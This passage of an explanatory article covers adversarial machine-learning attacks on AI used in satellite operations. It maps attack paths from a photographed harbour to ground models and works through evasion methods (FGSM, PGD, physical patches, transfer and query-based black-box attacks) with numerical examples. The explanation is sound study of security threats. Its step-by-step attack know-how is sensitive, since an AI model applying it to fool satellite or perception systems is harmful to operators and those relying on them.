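# Adversarial machine learning attacks on AI systems that support satellite operations

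## What does AI do in satellite operations, and where can an attacker reach it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and of the defences against them. An attacker may want to make a model give a wrong answer, or to learn something about the model or its training data. Satellite operators use such models to sort images, watch for faults and help plan manoeuvres, and have begun to test models that control the spacecraft itself.

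A satellite system has three segments. The space segment is the spacecraft. The ground segment is the stations, control centres and data centres that command the spacecraft and process its data. The user segment is the terminals and receivers people use to access the service. *Space Threat Landscape* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds human resources as a fourth segment. The spacecraft has a payload, which is the camera, radio or instrument the mission exists to carry, and a bus, which powers and orients the spacecraft and provides computing and the command link.

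### How a model learns

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers from examples, and inference applies the finished formula to new input. Suppose a crude cloud detector multiplies the average brightness of an image, x, by one parameter, w, to get a cloud score. With w = 1, an image of brightness 0.5 scores 0.5. A person has labelled that image as cloudy, so the right score is 1. The loss measures the error, here as the squared difference, (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with w, here 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.5. It is negative, so increasing w slightly reduces the loss. Training moves w a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. With a step size (the learning rate) of 0.1, w rises to 1.05, the score rises to 0.525 and the loss falls to about 0.226. A real network has far more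 parameters and repeats this step over many images. An attacker can use the same kind of calculation with w held fixed to find which change to x would increase the loss.

### Which uses have flown

In the February 2026 workshop paper *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, Shigol, Peled and colleagues map the uses of machine learning onto the parts of a satellite system. They find that most applications are still based on simulations or testbed studies.

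Image analysis is the most developed use of AI aboard satellites. Traditional satellites send down every image, including cloudy ones, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) article *New satellite to show how AI advances Earth observation*, and this wastes limited radio capacity. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) describes ESA's 2020 mission Φ-Sat-1 as a pioneering exception, which carried a cloud detector so that it could discard useless images before transmission. Its successor, Φsat-2, is a 9 kg CubeSat (a small satellite built from standard-sized units) launched in August 2024. ESA's *Facts and figures* lists six applications for it, including cloud, vessel and wildfire detection, and ESA scheduled its operational phase for April 2025 to March 2026. The Irish firm Ubotica has put its chips on ten missions, according to IO+'s *How AI satellites are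 transforming maritime security* (2026), though that figure probably comes from the company. Published research lags behind these missions. Of the 63 papers on machine learning aboard Earth-orbiting satellites that Lange and colleagues had collected by early 2024, seven reported tests in orbit.

A spacecraft needs relative navigation to approach another object, for instance to dock with it. The central step is pose estimation, which computes the other object's position and orientation relative to the camera. Shigol and colleagues have no separate entry for relative navigation in their map. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out that an earlier study of attacks on a pose estimator used a space-related dataset, without even simulated flight software. The most closely related use of AI to have flown is attitude control, in which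 a spacecraft turns itself. In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory, or AFRL (2026), reported that it had uploaded a neural network to a CubeSat and that the network had controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. AFRL's engineers had trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward. A watchdog for unfamiliar situations and a guardrail on the vehicle's state ran in "shadow mode", which meant the engineers could see how each would have responded, but neither could control the satellite.

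AI for link management is still mostly confined to the ground and to simulators. To counter jamming, researchers have tested classifiers that recognise which frequencies are busy, and have simulated agents that move a transmission away from an adaptive jammer. Shigol and colleagues call this work experimental. In beam hopping, a satellite switches its radio beams among areas on the ground as demand shifts. Learned schedulers for this task have raised throughput in simulation but have not been deployed in orbit. AI for routing and resource allocation in satellite networks is at about the same stage.

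Telemetry is the stream of temperatures, voltages and other readings that a spacecraft sends about its health. A model can learn the normal pattern and flag departures from it. Human operators use the model's output as advice, and Shigol and colleagues think studies often overestimate how well machine learning performs at this task. They also score anti-jamming control and telemetry-based fault detection as especially vulnerable to attack, though they say neither yet acts alone on an operational satellite.

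Traffic planning covers collision avoidance and the scheduling of observations. It runs mainly in the ground segment, so an AI system for it can be in use without having flown on a satellite. Weber and Franke, in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, name Neuraspace as a company that already uses machine learning to support space-traffic management.

Companies are now testing some of this planning in orbit. Shield AI (2026), a US defence company, announced in August that its Hivemind software had run on a satellite belonging to NOVI Space. The satellite led a constellation with five virtual satellites, and Hivemind balanced imaging tasks against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. Over 24 hours the spacecraft executed 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and that SAFE, a software framework from the firm Sedaro, had approved. In a second experiment,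 Sedaro's software raised the rate at which the satellite initiated contacts over the Iridium network by 8 percentage points. These are the companies' own figures. The test is firm evidence of autonomous tasking in orbit but weaker evidence of learned tasking, because Shield AI does not say which parts of Hivemind come from machine learning.

### The path of one image

In a composite example, a satellite photographs a harbour where one ship is anchored. A small model on board rejects cloudy images, and a larger model on the ground counts ships for a customer.

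The ship's owner can paint the deck, cover the hull or place a decoy alongside to change the pixels that reach both models, and none of this requires access to a computer. The change does have to show up in the image despite distance, haze and the camera's limited resolution.

An imaging satellite's sensor converts light into numbers. An attacker can blind the satellite with a laser, but this is crude and conspicuous. Malicious software already on the spacecraft could read the numbers or alter them before the model receives them, but the attacker would first have to break in. Radiation also degrades images and flips bits in memory, as Lange and colleagues describe. This makes attacks harder for defenders to recognize, because a strange output always has a possible innocent explanation.

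Suppose the cloud filter on the satellite discards any frame with a cloud score above 0.7, and the image of the harbour scores 0.6. An attacker who can add 0.15 to the score causes the filter to discard the image. The satellite never sends it, so no analyst on the ground can check the score against the picture. When the ship counter on the ground makes an error, the image is still there to check.

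To change the filter itself, an attacker needs write access to its parameters. They could get it before launch, through a supplier or the developer's own computers, or after launch, by radio. Operators also use radio to send software to satellites in orbit. Open Cosmos, the prime contractor for Φsat-2, planned to upload two of the applications after launch, and AFRL's neural network was also sent by uplink. An attacker using radio would need a way to transmit and authorisation on the spacecraft's command system. Thummala and colleagues worry that rented ground stations make transmitting easier, because they give remote customers access to antennas.

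An attacker can jam the downlink signal, listen to it or try to replace it. Φsat-2 uses one two-way link for telemetry and commands and another for payload data. Someone who breaks into the payload link of such a satellite may see or alter the harbour picture, but that access does not let them command the spacecraft. According to ESA's slides on the mission, Φsat-2 also compresses images on board, and a decoder on the ground reconstructs them. The decoder is another component that must process whatever data arrives.

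The ground model is kept among ordinary computers, along with the archive of old images that engineers use to train its successors. An intruder or a dishonest employee could mislabel images in that archive or copy the model. Weber and Franke consider a compromised insider the most likely source of poisoned mission data. They also describe continuous learning, in which a system keeps training on the data it receives in use. The painted deck from the first step could then become a training example.

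Finally, an attacker can be a customer, who has a legitimate account and doesn't need to break into anything. A customer sees the ship count, perhaps with a confidence score, and can often ask for more. Weber and Franke warn that confidence scores make it easier to work out what was in the training data. Some customers get more than the model's results. According to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images*, the mission first planned to provide only the results of on-board processing, but now also provides Level 1 products, which are images from an earlier stage of processing. This helps developers, but it also means that a user may have both a model's output and something close to its input, which is useful to anyone who wants to imitate the model.

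An attacker with no access to the operator's systems can still reach the two ends of the path, the scene and the customer's account. Reaching anything between them requires intrusion, interference or inside help.

### Goals, capabilities and families of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning at which the attack takes place. It leaves conventional cyberattacks on the surrounding computers to other taxonomies. It also treats predictive systems, which classify or forecast, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images. According to Thummala and colleagues, the overwhelming majority of spacecraft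 uses are predictive.

Attacks on predictive systems have three possible goals. An attack on integrity makes the model perform against its purpose, as when the ship counter misses the ship. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. NIST uses "privacy" broadly enough to include a company's trade secrets. An attack on availability prevents others from getting timely, reliable service. One type, the energy-latency attack, uses inputs that make a model do more computation than it should, which would do more harm on a battery-powered spacecraft than in a data centre.

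The list of capabilities has six entries. The first four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs at the time of use, which NIST calls testing data. The fifth is query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on an attacker who can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. In the harbour example, the shipowner controls inputs, the customer has query access, and the dishonest archivist controls training data.

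The main families of attack combine these elements as follows.

| Attack family | What the attacker does | Goal | Example with the ship counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes a trained model's input so that its output is wrong | Integrity | Paints the deck so that the model misses the ship |
| Poisoning | Corrupts a model through its training data or training process | Integrity or availability | Mislabels ships in the archive before the next training run |
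| Model extraction | Copies a model's behaviour by querying it and training on the answers | Privacy | Builds a rival ship counter from a customer account |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data, or typical features of it, from a model or its outputs | Privacy | Recovers the typical look of a class of vessel |
| Membership inference | Decides whether a particular record was in the training set | Privacy | Learns whether the operator trained on a certain picture of a naval base |

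Poisoning happens during training, and the other four attacks happen during deployment. Gradient inversion, which is related to model inversion, reconstructs data from the updates that several parties exchange while training a model together (federated learning). NIST lists inversion under "data reconstruction".

An adversarial example is an input altered by a deliberately computed change that makes a model err. Evasion is a wider term that also covers changes nobody computed, such as a tarpaulin that happens to hide a ship from the model. The tarpaulin would be an adversarial example only if someone had calculated the pattern on it.

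### Why knowledge is a separate question

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most observe its outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box knowledge more broadly to include the training data. Taken literally, that definition would leave a white-box membership-inference attacker with nothing to find out, but when they discuss membership inference, they use the term only for knowledge of the architecture and parameters.

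An attacker's knowledge of the model may be a rough guide to which attacks are common in practice, but it does not define the attack families, because several occur in both white-box and black-box settings. Thummala and colleagues list poisoning, model inversion and backdoors (poisoning that plants a hidden trigger) as common white-box attacks, and evasion, model extraction and membership inference as common black-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues, however, describe membership inference in both settings, although most published attacks are black-box. They also report that attackers can reconstruct data with only query access or by working from the parameters. The early evasion attacks on neural networks needed white-box access, because the researchers computed gradients inside the model. Poisoning can require no knowledge of the parameters, since an archivist can mislabel pictures without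 ever seeing the model. In their own poisoning experiment, a simulation with NASA flight software, Thummala and colleagues tampered with the learning rate and remarked that this choice of target did not depend on white-box access.

An operator who took the list as a rule might wrongly conclude that secret parameters rule out inversion, or that publishing a model adds nothing to the risk of membership inference. Knowledge of the model mostly changes how an attacker proceeds and how much effort it takes. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate the gradient directly, while one who doesn't has to estimate it from repeated queries, or build a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and work on that.

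A model's secrecy is hard to guarantee. Thummala and colleagues think insiders are the most likely white-box attackers, and they name the supply chain and the developer's office computers as other ways to obtain a model. The defender may even know less than the attacker, since flight-software teams often buy commercial components without access to the source code. Thummala and colleagues also think an intruder with write access to the spacecraft's command and data handling system is unlikely to bother with evasion, inversion or extraction, because the intruder can simply corrupt or delete the model. Those subtler attacks are better suited to outsiders, who can paint a ship or buy the satellite's images.

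## How does an evasion attack make a model misread its input?

An evasion attack uses the same gradient calculation as training, but the attacker adjusts the input instead of the parameters, and tries to increase the loss. The basic methods are white-box attacks, because they need the exact gradient.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for ones that maximised the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on different images.

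### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the image as a list of numbers, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label y* and minimises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y*). If a model sorts ships by type, an untargeted attack on a picture of a tanker succeeds when the model gives any other type, while a targeted attack with "fishing boat" as its chosen label succeeds only when the model gives that label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that untargeted attacks on a model with many classes can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for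 another.

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, state that an "oracle", such as the human eye, should ideally still give the original answer after an attack changes the input. Nobody has a formula for the human eye, so researchers instead limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget ε. They can limit the largest change to any one value (the ℓ∞ norm), which allows a faint change to every pixel. They can also limit the length of the whole change as a vector (the ℓ2 norm), or the number of values that change (the ℓ0 norm), which allows drastic changes to a few pixels.

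The value of the budget ε depends on the brightness scale. A budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale is about 0.03 on a 0–1 scale. A budget can also be too large for a meaningful test. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0–1 scale can turn any picture uniformly grey.

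### The fast gradient sign method

The loss of a neural network is a complicated function of the input, but over a short distance a straight line may approximate it. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to input i, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget, and it then contributes ε|gᵢ|. The best change under the approximation is therefore

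δ = ε × sign(g)

and it raises the loss by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs one gradient calculation. The size of each gᵢ drops out because every input has its own allowance, and there is no reason to leave any of it unused.

An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all inputs, so the attacker should make larger changes to the inputs to which the model is more sensitive. Balda and colleagues derive the best linearised change for norms of this kind, and under ℓ2 it is proportional to the gradient. They also calculate the smallest budget with which the linearised attack can succeed. It is the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the correct class and its nearest rival, divided by a measure of the size of the margin's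 gradient. For a per-pixel budget, that measure is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, |g₁| + … + |gₙ|.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on public image datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people could still read them. On one ordinary photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit image can record, changed the classification by GoogLeNet, a large network of the time.

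### Ten thousand small changes

A linear cloud detector might have 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and a constant to get a score, and reports cloud when the score is above zero. One cloudy image scores 1.5.

The gradient of this score is the list of weights. To lower the score, an attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by 0.02 (assuming none is already at the end of its range). Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 together lower it by 2.0. The score drops from 1.5 to −0.5 and the detector reports clear sky, although no pixel has changed by more than about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

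If each pixel instead moves by the same 0.02 up or down at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical size of a sum of n independent contributions grows with √n, so the score typically changes by about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. The image still scores about 1.5, and the detector still reports cloud.

Random noise of this size would flip the answer only if its effect were 75 times as large as usual, which will never happen in practice. The worst-case change is 100 times as effective as the random one. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so with a million inputs it would be 1,000. An operator therefore can't infer that a model resists attack from its good performance on noisy images. Adding noise to the training images also does little good. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random changes of ±ε, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

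For a linear model the straight-line approximation is exact, so FGSM finds the best possible attack under a per-pixel budget. The smallest budget that can bring the detector to its threshold is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1.5 / 100 = 0.015 per pixel.

### Taking many steps

A deep network's gradient can change direction within the budget. Suppose raising one input by 0.01 increases the loss from 0.5 to 1.5, but raising it by 0.02 returns the loss to 0.5. With an ε of 0.02, FGSM steps past the peak and does not increase the loss. An attacker who takes steps of 0.005 and recalculates the gradient after each one will stop near the peak.

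Projected gradient descent (PGD) works this way. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(gradient at xₜ))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. For a per-pixel budget the projection is simple clipping, so any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. The attacker can run the procedure from several starting points and keep the most damaging result. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Kurakin and colleagues had already used the repeated, clipped step without the random start. They moved each pixel by one brightness level at a time.

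Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network, which they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With an attack budget of 8 out of 255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. They also found that networks trained only against FGSM with a large budget had no resistance to PGD. A supplier who tests a model only with FGSM may therefore report in good faith that it is robust when it isn't.

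PGD might still miss the change that raises the model's loss most. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. It ended at many different points, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack based on gradients will do much better. The restarts are good evidence of this for the networks they tested but not a proof, and they accept that isolated points with much higher loss may exist. A failed PGD attack therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust, although a successful one does prove that it is vulnerable.

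### When the output is a number

A model that estimates a position has no boundary between right and wrong classes to cross. The attacker can instead maximise the distance between the estimate before and after the change:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with δ within the budget

*Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) uses a close variant of this, the squared error between the estimate and the true value. Success can then be defined in different ways. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires the output to move by at least a set threshold. If the score of the linear detector above were a distance in metres, the same change of 0.02 per pixel would shift the estimate by 2 metres, which is trivial at a range of 10 kilometres but could cause a collision during docking.

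When a model has several outputs, the input change that moves one of them most may hardly move another. The Jacobian J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each input. A small input change δ shifts the outputs by approximately Jδ. Finding the δ that produces the largest shift is a standard calculation under an ℓ2 budget but much harder under a per-pixel budget. Balda and colleagues relate the regression problem to MaxCut, a notoriously difficult computer science problem, and use approximate methods.

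FGSM also has no direction to follow here, because it starts from the unchanged image. At that point the distance between the two estimates is zero, which is the minimum, so the squared distance has a gradient of zero. PGD avoids this problem by starting from a random change to the image, and working from the Jacobian also avoids it.

An attacker may not want to cause the largest possible error. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) points out that an untargeted attack can produce a forecast so unrealistic that someone notices. It describes targeted attacks, which push the output towards a chosen value, and "semi-targeted" attacks, which keep it within chosen bounds. The same reasoning applies to a position estimate, since a spacecraft may reject a sudden jump but accept a small, plausible error.

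Good accuracy on ordinary data does not ensure that a linear model will withstand an attack either. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) derives conditions under which a linear model's ordinary test error falls to zero as the number of inputs grows, while its error under attack grows without limit.

### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to local linearity. Designers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear pieces because these are easier to train, but a nearly linear function of many inputs has the same weakness as the cloud detector. If the average weight has size m, a change of ε in each of n inputs can move the sum by εmn, which grows with n even though the change to each pixel stays small. This account explains why a method as crude as FGSM works and why random noise doesn't. It also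 helps to explain transferability, because models that learn the same task may end up with similar weights. In a test on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models misclassified an example, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When a much less linear type of network replaced the linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%.

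They admit that linearity doesn't explain all of the deep network's mistakes, and later work has found more direct problems with the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the path from an image to its FGSM version into the stretches on which the network is exactly linear. The original and altered images were on different stretches, and the path was less linear than one in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That may be too strong, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. But Mądry and colleagues also found effective perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image, which would reduce the loss if the linear approximation held. Linearity is probably a large part of why attacks that need little computation work, but it doesn't explain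 why a model gives weight to patterns that people can't see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns an evasion attack exploits are useful for classification. They define a feature as any number that can be computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a model will learn a faint texture that predicts "ship" as readily as it learns a hull.

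"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 images. Each image was given a small adversarial change that made an ordinary model assign it to another class, and was then relabelled with that class. A picture that any person would still recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new model was trained on these images and tested on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3% when the new classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, every class had one fixed replacement, so the visible content always pointed to the wrong answer, yet the new model still scored 43.7%. It could have learned to recognise real cats only from the faint changes, so those changes must contain predictive information.

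This also explains transferability better. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn some of the same fragile features, so a change that alters those features will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original model's adversarial examples.

The experiment shows only that some adversarial examples come from fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite examples by Preetum Nakkiran that don't use such features, don't transfer and that a new model can't learn anything from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many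 belong to things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

Neither account describes what happens inside the network, which Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) try to explain in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, which is called superposition. The concepts then have to overlap, so a change that targets one disturbs others. Stevinson and colleagues show in artificial settings that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that it may be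 the main cause. In toy models, they found that changing either the overlap or the robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only that changing robustness changed the overlap, so the evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples still comes from toy models.

Another possible explanation is that models behave well on images like their training data and badly just outside that range. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that this can't be the full explanation, because other researchers have also found adversarial examples inside the range. Gorton and Lewis say there is still no consensus on the mechanism.

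### When the change must exist in the physical world

All of these calculations assume that the attacker can set each pixel. The shipowner in the harbour can only paint a deck, and the atmosphere, optics and sensor alter the pattern before it reaches the model.

Kurakin and colleagues ran an early test of whether adversarial examples still work after being photographed. They printed altered images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. The classifier still misread a large fraction of them, although the attack did not account for the camera. The conditions were favorable, with indoor lighting and the phone pointed almost straight at the page. Other researchers soon found that such examples often failed when the viewpoint changed.

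The cloud detector shows why fine patterns are fragile. Suppose its weights have no spatial pattern and the camera blurs every block of 100 neighbouring pixels into their average. The attacker's increases and decreases of 0.02 mostly cancel within each block, so the shift in the score falls from 2.0 to about 0.02, no more than random noise would cause. An attacker who knows about the blur can choose one change for each block, but the weights within a block also mostly cancel. The attacker would then have to change each block by about 0.19 to move the score by 1.5, compared with 0.015 per pixel without the blur.

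Planning for such distortions is the idea behind Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), a method from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker defines a range of viewing conditions, such as angles, distances, lighting and camera noise, and maximises the average success over all of them:

maximise the average over t of log P(target class | t(x′)), minus a penalty for visible change

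Here x′ is the altered object and t is one random viewing condition. At each step a computer simulates a batch of conditions, averages their gradients and adjusts the object. Suppose one pattern lowers the cloud score by 2.0 in clear air and 0.4 in haze, while a second lowers it by 1.6 in both. If the attack must lower the score by at least 1.5, the first pattern works only in clear air, while the second works in both conditions. EOT would select the second pattern because its average reduction is larger.

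Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed to mislead an image classifier, then photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier called it a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16% and was right in 2%. It classified a baseball textured to pass as an espresso as one in 59% of photographs and correctly in 10%. Both textures had to allow for colour errors in printing. In general, misleading the classifier under a wider range of conditions required a larger change to the object.

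In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues used a conspicuous patch that covers a small area of the image but can change the pixels there by any amount. They averaged over backgrounds, positions, rotations and sizes so that one patch would work in any scene. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed patch was placed beside the banana. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier has to give one label to a whole scene, so it learns to pick out the most striking item. They would not expect the patch to hide other objects from a detector, which labels each object separately. They recommend keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright. The patch worked against a phone app it was not designed for only when it filled a significant fraction of the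 picture.

An attacker who controls less of the image has to change each pixel more. With control of 1,000 of the cloud detector's 10,000 pixels, an attacker has to change each by more than 0.15 to flip a score of 1.5. An attacker who controls only 100 can't flip it, because changing all of them from black to white moves the score by only 1.0. Real networks can be far more sensitive to local changes than this linear model. Brown and colleagues cite a digital attack that fooled a classifier on most CIFAR-10 images by changing a single pixel in each.

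The attacker also has to be able to make the pattern. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) accounted for this in the optimisation by using a mask to confine the change to the surface of a road sign and a penalty to discourage colours that a printer could not reproduce. They computed the pattern from real photographs of signs as well as simulated distortions, because simulation can miss physical effects. The resulting black and white stickers resembled graffiti. A classifier they had built misread the altered stop sign as the target sign they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

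Researchers disagreed about how widely such results applied. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that one group found the best object detectors of the time unaffected by the altered stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues had attacked a classifier that received an already cropped image of the sign, whereas a detector must first find the sign in the scene. They later extended their method to a detector. The camera-sticker attack places an inconspicuous dotted sticker on the lens, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each object. On a satellite, this would require access to the camera before launch.

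## How can an attacker fool a model without seeing inside it?

An attacker who cannot read a model's parameters cannot calculate its gradient. Four common workarounds are to calculate the gradient of a surrogate model, estimate the target's gradient from the scores it returns, search for an input that fools the target using only its final decisions, or copy the target and attack the copy.

### Transfer from a surrogate model

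In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains a model that does a similar job to the target, computes an adversarial example on it with a white-box method such as PGD, and gives that example to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a strict version in which the attacker sends the target no queries while making the example. The attacker has to know roughly what the target does but doesn't have to see its output, although without the output the attacker can't tell whether the attack worked.

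Suppose the linear cloud detector, with its 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, gives a cloudy image a score of 1.5. The surrogate's weights have the same size, but their signs match the target's at only 80% of the pixels. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. This lowers the target's score by 0.0002 at each of 8,000 pixels and raises it by the same amount at each of the other 2,000. The target's score falls by 1.2 to 0.3, so it still detects cloud. With 90% agreement, the score would fall by 1.6 to −0.1, and the attack would succeed. A larger change per pixel can make up for a worse surrogate. With a change of 0.05, agreement at two-thirds of the pixels is enough.

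Ordinary white-box attacks tend to exploit quirks of the surrogate. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), a paper on object recognition in remote sensing, notes that FGSM and PGD transfer poorly and that momentum helps. With momentum, the attacker adds each new gradient to a running total of earlier ones, so the steps follow directions that stay useful. Attackers can also average the gradients of several surrogates, or make the change look like a natural effect such as fog, as in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

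An attacker can't easily know in advance which surrogate will work best. *Defense That Attacks* argues that robust models make better surrogates, but *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no significant link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the common practice of testing with a single undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate can overestimate how well attacks transfer.

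### Estimating the gradient from scores

This route requires that the attacker can submit chosen images and see a numerical score for each. In the simplest method, the attacker records the score with one input value slightly above its original value, then with it the same amount below. In the cloud detector, moving a pixel up and down by 0.01 produces two scores that differ by 0.0002. Dividing that difference by 0.02, the gap between the two pixel values, gives the pixel's weight, 0.01.

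The method takes two queries per input value. A 256 by 256 image with 13 spectral bands, the number that Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites record, has 851,968 values, so the attacker needs about 1.7 million queries for one gradient. At one query a second, that takes nearly 20 days. Ten steps of PGD would need 17 million queries.

The attacker can save queries by changing every value at once in a random direction u. If F is the score and σ a small step, then

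(F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)) / 2σ

is the slope of the score along u. The attacker multiplies u by this slope, repeats the process with many random directions and averages the results. The parts of the directions that have nothing to do with the gradient mostly cancel, and the parts that lie along it add up. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, combined this estimate with PGD.

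The estimate is noisy, but an attacker with a per-pixel budget needs only the sign of each entry, and the attack can work even if some signs are wrong. Suppose the budget for the cloud detector is 0.05 per pixel. The pixel-by-pixel method takes 20,000 queries. Using 2,000 random directions takes 4,000 queries and gets the sign right for about two-thirds of the pixels. The wrong signs cancel half the effect of the right ones, so the score shifts by about 1.7, a third of the maximum of 5.0. That is enough to flip a score of 1.5.

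With a budget of 0.02, the largest possible shift is only 2.0. The attacker must get about seven-eighths of the signs right, which takes about 26,000 queries, more than the pixel-by-pixel method needs. Random directions therefore save queries only when the budget is large enough for the attack to succeed with many signs wrong. This is usually the case for deep networks, because tiny changes are enough to fool them.

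*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't use the gradient. It picks a direction at random from a set of directions that don't overlap, such as single pixels, and adds a small step in that direction. If that doesn't lower the score, it subtracts the step instead. In the cloud detector, each pixel changed by 0.05 in the right direction lowers the score by 0.0005, so the attacker has to change about 3,000 pixels. Half of the first tries are in the wrong direction and need a second query, so the attack takes about 4,500 queries. The detector must also report its score with enough decimal places to show a change of 0.0005.

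Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how restricting what an attacker can see affects targeted attacks on a classifier of ordinary photographs. They tested three restrictions, all with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

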